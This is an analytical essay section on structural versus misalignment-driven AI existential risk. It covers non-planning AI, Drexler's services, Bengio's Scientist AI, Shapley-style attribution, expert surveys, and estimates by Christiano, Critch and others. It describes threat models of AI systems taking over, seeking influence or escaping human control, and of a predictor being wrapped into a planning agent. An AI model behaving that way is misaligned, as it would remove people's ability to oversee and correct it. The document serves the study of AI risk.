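The caseworkers in the benefits office would lose their skills whether their software planned ahead or only sorted applications into two piles. To test the other pathways in the same way, we can suppose that every AI system in them lacks runtime search, however thoroughly developers train it, while the people, rivalries and weapons stay the same. We then ask whether the harm would still follow and whether it could still become an existential catastrophe.

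This section considers a counterfactual, because people in 2026 widely use AI systems as agents that plan. It shows which dangers would remain if developers gave up such systems, as some researchers want them to.

### The test applied to each pathway

A "yes" in the table means that the harm could still follow, however likely or unlikely it is.

| Pathway | Strict sense: no AI system plans | Weak sense: no AI system has an unintended goal | Premise that decides |
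|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened nuclear deterrence | Yes | Yes | States get better at finding weapons faster than at hiding them |
| Automatic retaliation | Yes | Yes | Nobody has time to check a false alarm |
| Feedback loops and shared flaws | Yes | Yes | Nobody outside the loop can stop it or repair the damage |
| Competition that lowers safety | Only for harm the race causes directly | Only for harm the race causes directly | The final harm doesn't come from a misaligned agent |
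| Measures that stop serving their purpose | In part | Depends on what the owners asked for | People can't correct the measures in time |
| Production Web | No, as Critch tells it | Disputed | The firms' AI doesn't warn the owners |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only if AI that doesn't plan can replace people | Yes for most people, doubtful for leaders | Institutions stop needing people, and leaders let it happen |
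| Delegation and lost skills | Yes | Yes | People can't relearn the work or take back authority |

The two nuclear pathways clearly remain if no AI system plans, because the AI only supplies speed or information and the weapons do the damage. Feedback loops and lost skills also remain, but people have so far been able to reverse the harm they have caused.

Of these pathways, the Production Web depends most on AI systems that plan, although Critch introduces the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* as ones in which no single human or automated agency causes humanity's death. Even when no single agency is responsible, a story can still depend on many systems that plan, or on many that have the wrong goals.

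### Could AI that doesn't plan replace managers and officials?

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest pathway to classify. People keep the influence that comes from being needed unless AI can do nearly all their work, and much of what managers and officials do looks like planning.

Some of the work given to AI systems does not require planning. Deciding a routine benefits claim is mostly classification. A system can also learn good responses in training and then apply them without comparing alternatives. For example, two sellers' pricing systems can keep colluding by following a finished list of prices. Such a system may fail in unfamiliar situations, for which it has learned no response.

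*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to think this weakness matters less for machines than for people. A manufacturer of self-driving cars pools the experience of its whole fleet, so a thousand cars gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each government office has a certain kind of emergency once every 50 years. Most managers would never see one, but 10,000 offices running the same software would have about 200 a year between them, and developers could train the next version on all of them.

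Pooling experience doesn't help with events that are new everywhere, or with human opponents who study the software and change their tactics. Some people would have to stay to deal with these, but perhaps not many. If AI that doesn't plan could handle 95% of the work of managers and officials, most of them would lose the influence they get from being needed, and the few who did the rest would gain some. The strict sense therefore seems compatible with most people becoming unnecessary, but not everyone. Nobody has tested this on a real institution.

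Keeping planning out is also difficult, because a system that only predicts can easily become part of one that plans. Suppose a firm has a program that predicts the profit from any proposal. A manager who queries it about 20 proposals and picks the best is doing the search herself. A few lines of code could run the same 20 queries and carry out the winning proposal automatically. The combined system would then use runtime search, even though the predictor hadn't changed. A firm that wanted to save the manager's salary would have a reason to write that code.

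### Drexler's AI services

Drexler's report describes an alternative to advanced AI as one general agent with a goal. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. In medical research, for example, different systems could propose experiments, allocate money and criticise one another's plans, while people oversaw the work. No system would have the goal of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap test subjects to achieve it.

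Drexler's services do plan. They include engineering design, and some are agents with limited tasks. But his model avoids having a system that pursues an open-ended goal across the whole world, so it is a better guide to the weak sense than to the strict one.

Drexler also expects AI to take over tactical decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. He sees little competitive pressure for leaders to hand over strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader short of time could glance at the list and choose by instinct. This supports Davidson's doubt that presidents and chief executives would lose power to truthful, obedient AI. The argument applies less to officials and middle managers, whose decisions are often too routine to need a leader's judgement.

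Drexler's main example of unhurried strategy is nuclear strategy, which the United States has revised over decades. That strategy still provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. People can therefore keep control of strategy and take their time over it, yet still approve the kind of rapid response that makes a false alarm so dangerous.

Drexler devotes a chapter to the risks that would remain:

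- People could use AI services to build dangerous general agents. Drexler thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.
- Malicious people would have more powerful tools, though defenders would too.
- Useful services could threaten other people's jobs, privacy or military security without anyone meaning harm.
- Companies could sell services that please the people they harm, as they already do with addictive games.
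- Services that interact might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

The third and fourth risks are structural and can arise without an AI that has its own goals. Drexler offers no technical fix for either, and says the harm from seductive services may raise intractable questions of values and policy. He also sees a particularly difficult problem in systems that people build to make as much money as possible. These systems might fall outside his model, but investors have an obvious reason to want them.

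About four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had expected. In 2026, companies sell general-purpose models that act as agents, which is closer to the picture he argued against, but customers mostly give them limited tasks, which is closer to the AI services he described.

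### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is intelligent but has no goals and can only answer questions. They say agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They claim an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would reduce most categories of that risk.

The system would have two parts. The first would suggest theories that explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better. The second would use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. The system would keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs some lasting record of what it is trying to achieve.

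A system like this would count as non-planning in the strict sense, since it estimates probabilities without comparing actions it might take. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness broadly enough to include even some classifiers. A classifier that only learns to match its data has no preference, but it gains one if its designers artificially give one category double weight. By that standard, a missile-warning system tuned to report an attack when the evidence is unclear has a slight preference, even though it never plans.

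Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. Someone could also turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer, and feeding the result into the next question. They propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and block those too likely to cause harm. But they say these risks also require laws and international treaties.

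Predictions can also make themselves come true. Suppose the system forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If it forecasts 90% instead, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be correct once customers had seen it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast.

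That solution works less well for the arrest-prediction tool that Critch and Russell describe. Scientist AI could estimate an applicant's chance of arrest assuming that no employer would see the estimate. But employers could still use the estimate to turn people away, so the feedback loop would continue even though the system has no goal.

The same is true of nuclear deterrence. An AI system that is very good at explaining data would probably be good at finding submarines in sensor data, and a navy that owned one could decide what its safety checks allowed. So AI without goals could leave some structural pathways untouched and make others worse. This doesn't refute Bengio and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with loss of control. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues more broadly that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would provide and the lower barriers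 to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes control.

Competition could also prevent anyone from relying on Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve this. They hope that a safer way to get many of the benefits would make coordination easier. A developer that was alone in adopting their proposal would still have to compete with companies selling agents.

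### How most of the risk can have two different causes

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Structural risk, in his sense, can include an AI getting out of control. Even the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, involve races between developers and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

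Others hold that most of the risk comes from misaligned agents. *The Problem* argues that building superintelligent systems with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. If so, the catastrophe depends on what governments let developers do as well as on the systems' goals.

Krueger thought the word "accident" made a negligent disaster sound unforeseeable, but several people who replied to him defended the word. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, which Krueger called a good point. He still worried that "accident" makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution.

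Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wanted to keep some way of saying that an AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, because in his experience newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI are about people who want to cause harm. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. In his example, two countries use AI to fight a war, both systems do what the generals intended, and humanity dies in the crossfire. That catastrophe would be structural in the weak sense.

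Byrnes also said he couldn't tell how much of the argument was about the connotations of a word and how much was about how a catastrophe would happen. There may be less disagreement about the second question than the rival majorities suggest, because one catastrophe can need both causes. Consider 100 imagined catastrophes, with invented numbers:

| What the catastrophe needs | Number |
|---|---|
| Competitive pressure and a misaligned agent | 70 |
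| Competitive pressure only | 15 |
| A misaligned agent only | 10 |
| Neither, because someone causes it deliberately | 5 |

In the first group, a company might rush out a system it hasn't tested properly, and the system then takes over. Either a slower race or a better-aligned system would have prevented the takeover. Competitive pressure is necessary in 85 of the 100 catastrophes and a misaligned agent in 80, so attributing 85% of the risk to structure and attributing 80% to misaligned agents are both correct. The two shares add up to 165% because 70 of the catastrophes count toward both.

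Of the 100 catastrophes, the weak sense applies only to the 15 that need competitive pressure but no misaligned agent. If AI has to plan in ten of those 15, the strict sense applies to the other five. The structural share could therefore be 85%, 15% or 5%, depending on the definition.

### Dividing the credit

Deciding in advance where to count overlapping cases can make the shares add up to 100%. Critch does this in the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. If people lose control of AI and then die out because industry no longer serves them, he counts that as extinction from loss of control, because by then people can no longer prevent it. His separate figure for industrial dehumanization covers only cases without loss of control. In the example, a similar rule would assign 80 catastrophes to misaligned agents and 15 to competitive pressure. Counting the overlap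 under competitive pressure instead would assign 10 to misaligned agents and 85 to competitive pressure.

Critch has also mentioned the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A cause's Shapley value is the amount it contributes when the causes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

When a catastrophe needs both competitive pressure and a misaligned agent, the cause added second gets all the credit, because nothing happens until both are present. Each cause comes second in one of the two possible orders, so on average each gets half the credit. Competitive pressure therefore gets 35 of the 70 shared catastrophes plus its own 15, for a total of 50. Misaligned agents get the other 35 plus their own 10, for a total of 45, and the remaining five are attributed to deliberate harm.

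These numbers add up to 100, but they don't show how many catastrophes a remedy would prevent:

| | Competitive pressure | Misaligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by removing this cause while the other remains | 85 | 80 |
| Prevented by removing this cause after the other has gone | 15 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 45 |

With two causes, the Shapley value is halfway between the first two rows, which here is 50 catastrophes. Someone deciding whether to work on slowing the race would want to know which row applies. Ending the competitive pressure would prevent 85 catastrophes if alignment is likely to fail, but only 15 more if other people are about to solve alignment.

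The Shapley value also gives the same split for the 70 shared catastrophes, which removing either cause would prevent, and for catastrophes that either cause would bring about alone. In the second kind, whichever cause is added first gets all the credit, so each cause still averages one half, even though removing only one would prevent nothing.

The result also depends on how finely the causes are divided. Suppose each of the 70 shared catastrophes requires rivalry between companies, rivalry between countries and a misaligned agent. Counting the two rivalries separately gives each of the three causes a third of the credit. The total for competitive pressure then rises from 50 to about 62, and that for misaligned agents falls from 45 to about 33, although the catastrophes are the same.

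## What surveys of experts say about the share

An August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers had answer options that specified where to count a catastrophe with two causes. It came closer to asking for the share of risk from structural pathways than two surveys published in 2026.

The survey went to 135 people, mostly at leading research organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, with an "Other" option for everything else. A researcher who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely could therefore still say which kind was most likely.

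The last column below sorts the options by the weak sense, in which no AI system pursues a goal its owners did not intend.

| Option | What happens | Structural in the weak sense? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | No |
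| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI pursues what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Disputed |
| War | People fight a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI | Often |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | No |
| Other | Anything else | Unknown |

Part 1 counted only if neither of the first two scenarios also occurred. A takeover by a system that a company had rushed out would therefore be counted under "Superintelligence", even if competition was the only reason for the rush. This makes the survey a much better guide to the weak sense than to Krueger's broader idea of structural risk, which would include that takeover.

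### Medians, means and a range for 2020

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". The organisers' summary gives only ranges for the named scenarios, so it doesn't show whether war scored higher than misuse.

It is tempting to add up the medians of the structural scenarios, but the total would be misleading. Suppose three researchers each divide 100% among three scenarios, with these invented answers:

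| | War | Misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third researcher | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians add up to only 30%, because how strongly one researcher believes in a scenario doesn't affect its median. The real survey had a similar gap. The medians for the three misaligned-AI scenarios (the first three options listed) add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when the organisers added up each person's three answers first, the median total was 50%.

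Means, by contrast, add up to 100% if the same people answer every question and each person's answers add up to 100%. The published means probably add up to slightly more. If the lowest of the five was 15% and the highest was 18%, all six add up to between 103% and 112%. Rounding can explain at most three percentage points of the excess. Any excess beyond that would have to come from answers that didn't add up to 100%, or from questions that some people skipped.

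The next table shows the structural share under three definitions, calculated from the means. The last column scales the means down to add up to 100%.

| What counts as structural | Share from the published means | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| War only | 15–18% | 13–17% |
| War and part 1 | 30–36% | 28–34% |
| War, part 1 and "other" | 55–61% | 50–58% |

So the structural share could be anywhere from about one-eighth to more than half, depending on how one classifies two of the six options.

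The highest figure is probably too high. Respondents who explained their "other" answers mostly described scenarios that nobody had written about publicly, and some of these may well have involved misaligned agents. The organisers also grouped part 1 with the misaligned AI scenarios, which fits Christiano's view that part 1 results from a failure of intent alignment.

The lowest figure isn't a firm minimum either. The war option includes wars that start because AI has weakened nuclear deterrence, which are structural. But it also includes wars of conquest by a government that thinks its AI weapons will win, and malice explains those better than incentives do. The survey also didn't ask whether the AI systems in a war would have to plan, so it can't provide a share in the strict sense.

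Averaging people's shares also gives everyone equal weight, however much risk they see. Suppose one researcher thinks the total risk is 2% and half of it is structural, while another thinks it is 40% and a tenth is structural. Their shares average 30%. But their structural risk averages 2.5% and their total risk averages 21%, so structural risk is only about 12% of the average total. The 2020 figures are averages of people's shares, so they describe what researchers thought a catastrophe would look like, not how a typical estimate of total risk divides up.

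### How much the researchers disagreed

Most respondents gave the five scenarios quite different probabilities, even though the averages were similar. Of the 75 respondents, 89% gave at least two of the six options a probability of 10% or less, and about half gave at least two of them 5% or less. At least one respondent gave each option 70% or more.

The organisers measured this disagreement by the average distance of the answers from the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. If the researchers had split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. The actual disagreement was roughly one-third to two-thirds of that.

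The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. On a scale where 0 meant choosing at random and 6 meant being as sure as they would be of the odds of a fair die, their median rating was 2.

These results record opinion in 2020. Critch had not yet published the Production Web, and Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment would not appear for more than four years. A respondent who expected people to lose influence because institutions no longer needed them would have had to choose part 1 or "other". Of the respondents, 69% said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than when they first worked in the field. The organisers advised caution about the results and said they would change many things if they ran the survey again.

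### Twenty-four risks, rated one at a time

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that few surveys before 2026 compared different AI risks. The study asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the categories of the AI risk repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

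For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for two risks that are mainly about AI systems themselves and five that are close to structural pathways.

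| Risk | What it covers | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, hack or help make weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | AI that acts against human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |
| Power centralisation | Wealth and power going to those who control AI | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Races that lead to the release of unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
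| Governance failure | Rules and oversight that can't keep up | About 14% | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems | Above 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | Key decisions handed over to AI | Above 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges follow from two general findings by Saeri and colleagues. With pragmatic precautions, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. Those five include dangerous capabilities and power centralisation but none of the last three risks in the table.

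The experts considered power centralisation and competitive dynamics about as dangerous as misalignment over five years. The 95% confidence intervals are 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so either could easily rank above or below misalignment.

With precautions, experts' estimates fell by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and by seven for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues report that experts attributed the persistence of some risks to structural causes, such as economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, adds that guardrails on AI models alone may not fix these problems, which may also need competition policy and labour protections.

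The large fall for competitive dynamics is harder to interpret. A race is dangerous because each developer has a reason to skip precautions, but the second scenario assumes that organisations and governments take some. Experts who accepted that assumption were answering with part of the problem already removed, so their answers don't show how likely those precautions are in a race.

### Why one catastrophe can count several times

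These percentages aren't shares of a total, because they add up to more than 100%. The first five risks in the table add up to about 87%, and adding weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%, brings the sum to about 108%, with 18 risks still to add.

If a catastrophe needs both competitive pressure and a misaligned agent, an expert could reasonably count it under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The expert could also count it under governance failure if no regulator had the authority to stop the system's release.

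The definitions make such double counting more likely. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that raises the risk of unsafe and error-prone releases, so the harm nearly always comes from another risk on the list. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or plain failure. The taxonomy's separate labels work well for sorting documents, but a single catastrophe can fit several of them.

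The overlap also prevents anyone from working out the total risk. The study gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

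### What "catastrophic" includes

The study's catastrophic level starts at a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide) or $100 billion in losses. The COVID-19 pandemic killed several million people, so a similar event caused by AI would count as catastrophic but be far from existential.

The financial threshold is even lower in practice. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years, although AI is involved in only some of those crimes.

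The same level also includes outcomes that could be existential, such as human extinction or a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. Experts gave one probability for the whole level, so an 18% for power centralisation and a 17% for misalignment may refer to very different events. Some who rated power centralisation may have been thinking of an economic collapse, and some who rated misalignment may have been thinking of extinction. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm, so a very large financial loss was enough to make a risk catastrophic even if nobody died.

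Estimates are much lower when the threshold is a higher number of deaths. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the gap may reflect who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. But structural pathways could account for a very different share of events that kill a million people than of extinction risk. A financial crash caused by trading programs could easily kill a million people, but it is hard to see how it would cause extinction.

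### Who rated what, and over how long

The 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Among them, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 80 in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics. The percentages therefore come from partly different groups, and Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about their own subject. If that bias is stronger in one group than another, it distorts the comparison.

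One question avoided this by asking everyone to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. Overreliance on AI, which is close to the pathway of delegated decisions and lost skills, ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure, or that some risks come to mind more easily.

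Five years is also a short time for the slower pathways. In the benefits office, skills take at least as long to disappear as the experienced caseworkers take to retire, and gradual disempowerment needs whole economies to change. An expert could think one of these will probably end in permanent loss of control by 2070 and still give it a low probability for 2030. The study also acknowledges that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change. Both effects would make the slow structural risks look smaller relative to misuse and misalignment than they would over a century.

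### Catastrophes "directly caused by AI"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a longer period and uses a much higher threshold. It presents the ninth wave, carried out in May and June 2026, of a regular survey of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record at predicting events) and members of the public. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it (more than 800 million people at today's population).

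Forecasters gave the probability of such a catastrophe from any source, and of one "directly caused by AI", for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers about AI.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
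|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 was 15% with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all sources, which avoids the problem with adding or comparing medians. Among experts, the median share attributed to AI was about 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

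These figures measure AI's share of all catastrophic risk, not the structural share of AI risk. The survey could still be informative about structural risk if the word "directly" had a clear meaning, but it probably covers some structural pathways and not others. If AI weakens nuclear deterrence and human crews then fire the missiles, most people would probably not say that AI directly caused the deaths, but many of them would if software launched the missiles after a false alarm.

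The forecasters' explanations suggest that they interpreted the question in different ways. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. The share they gave AI seems to include wars and pandemics that AI only makes more likely. Others rejected that argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. The summary also uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", and the second phrase is much broader.

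An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two forecasters agree completely about the chances of a catastrophe by 2100:

| Kind of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned or misused AI kills people | 8% |
| AI makes a war between humans more likely | 4% |
| AI plays no part | 3% |
| Total | 15% |

A forecaster who takes "directly" literally counts only the 8% and attributes 53% of the total risk to AI. One who includes the war counts 12%, or 80% of the total. The actual median of 67% lies between these two, so it is compatible with either reading or a mixture. The structural share of AI risk is zero on the first reading, which excludes the war, and a third on the second.

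Entanglement will also complicate future surveys. Once nearly every hospital, bank and army uses AI, the share of catastrophes that involve AI could approach 100% even if AI made none of them more likely. To measure structural risk, researchers would have to ask experts whether a catastrophe would have happened without AI, and whether it would still have happened if every AI system had pursued only the goals its owners intended. They could also measure the share in the strict sense by asking whether the catastrophe would have happened if no AI system could plan.

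The same wave of the survey has some information about the causes of much smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An AI needs no goals to introduce an error into a power grid's software, so forecasters do take harm without goal-directed AI seriously at this scale. But an event with 50 deaths is far smaller than an existential catastrophe, and the two may have different causes.

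### Harm that a death count misses

Counting deaths within five years leaves out the slowest disasters. If pollution and scarcity caused by automated industry killed an extra 1% of people every year, about two in five would be dead after 50 years, but no five-year period would reach the 10% threshold. The gradual ending of the Production Web could therefore stay below that threshold for decades.

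The survey's 10% figure for AI also excludes any loss of power that doesn't kill people on a vast scale, even a permanent dictatorship over the whole world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the index the survey used. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. These changes might be reversible, and a few more authoritarian governments would not amount to an existential catastrophe.

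The same dictatorship would count as catastrophic on the Delphi study's scale even if nobody died. Two experts with the same beliefs about the future could therefore give structural risks a large share in one survey and almost none in the other.

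## What individual researchers' estimates say about the share

Unlike survey respondents, researchers who publish their own estimates can choose their categories, and some separate AI takeover from other ways AI could ruin the future. A few give breakdowns detailed enough to put rough limits on the structural share, though they weren't trying to measure it.

### Christiano's 46%

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This was the broadest of several estimates he gave of the chance of a really bad outcome from AI, and it is the sum of four parts.

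| Part | Probability | Could it include misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that people build takes over | 15% | Not mainly |
| AI that people build doesn't take over, but builds smarter AI that does | 7% | Not mainly |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | Yes, since Christiano also mentions terrorism |
| Some other permanent failure, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy" | 15% | Yes, if someone imposes the dystopia deliberately |

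The structural share depends on which parts count.

| What counts as structural | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other failures only | 15 ÷ 46 | 33% |
| Other failures and deaths without a takeover | (15 + 9) ÷ 46 | 52% |
| Both of these and takeover by AI's successors | (15 + 9 + 7) ÷ 46 | 67% |

The 67% figure is based on too broad an idea of a structural pathway. Competition might lead people to let AI design its own successors, but those successors would then govern the world without sharing human values, which doesn't fit the weak sense.

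The other two shares are too high because they include misuse. If half of the 9% and half of the 15% came from deliberate harm (an invented split), the remaining 12 percentage points would be 26% of the total. But Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require AI systems to seize power, so it could include a slow handover like the one in *What failure looks like*, which some people would call structural.

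Christiano said readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% another. If takeover, deaths without takeover and other failures could each be anywhere from half to one and a half times as likely as he said, the share from other failures could be anything from 14% to 59%, compared with 33% on his stated numbers.

He also assumed in his takeover estimate that people would try to prevent a takeover. In the discussion of his numbers, he guessed that AI built by people would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with his estimate of 15%, though he warned that "no effort" was not a very clear scenario. Still, someone who uses Krueger's broad idea of structural risk could count much of the takeover risk as structural too, because it depends so heavily on the incentives of developers and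 governments.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano has become more worried about the near future. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In a November interview, he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

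He gave other figures in a series of lectures that month. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as saying that the fastest possible development would make takeover "something like a coin flip". He also saw perhaps a 20% chance that misalignment would end normal life for his listeners within a year. This is higher than the 10% partly because it covers more outcomes, including collateral damage.

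These numbers all concern misaligned AI. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano's lectures defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems "pursuing goals" are in control and nobody can stop them. His 2023 definition didn't mention goals. Without a new figure for catastrophes that don't involve takeover, his structural share for 2026 is unknown. If his 22% for takeover had doubled to 44% and his 24% for everything else had stayed the same, the structural share would have fallen from 52% to 35% with no change in structural risk.

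### Critch's 85%

In the 2024 essay that introduced "industrial dehumanization", Critch estimated an 85% chance that AI would lead to human extinction by about 2050. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. The other 50 came from people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI after surviving its arrival. The second pathway makes up 50 ÷ 85, or 59%, of his total.

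This pathway fits the weak sense at best, because AGI can plan. It also involves willing humans. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until AI replaces them too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to think that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. The pathway is structural if competition drives it and these people only fail to resist, but it is closer to misuse if they steer the economy towards a world without humans.

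The share also depends on how far ahead one looks. Critch placed 80% of each risk in a particular period, dating extinction from when it would become inevitable rather than from when the last people would die.

| | Extinction inevitable by 2030 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 28% | 35% |
| Gradually ceding control | At most 10% | 50% |
| Second pathway's share | At most 26% | 59% |

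The 10% is a maximum because Critch assigned 40 of the 50 percentage points to the period between 2030 and 2040 and didn't say when the rest applied. Someone who asked him only about the next few years would have concluded that he was mostly worried about losing control of early AGI.

Critch didn't derive the 50% from smaller estimates. A commenter on the essay agreed that a slower failure involving many AI systems might account for at least as much existential risk as near-term loss of control, partly because early AI might be fairly easy to oversee. That suggests a share of about half or more for the slower failure, but the commenter thought both kinds of catastrophe were less likely than Critch did.

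### Duvenaud's missing breakdown

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit and others. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked him in August 2025 to divide his probability of doom between acute and gradual disempowerment, he gave only a total of 70% to 80%. By "doom" he meant that almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100, whether or not people are dead.

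The host then asked how much lower the number would be if a dynamic future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even one that Duvenaud doesn't find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would be 5% or 10%, for the chance that a single stable power takes over and gets its values mostly wrong. The difference is 60 to 75 percentage points, or 86% to 94% of his total. This difference may not be his structural share, even though it comes from futures in which competition wins.

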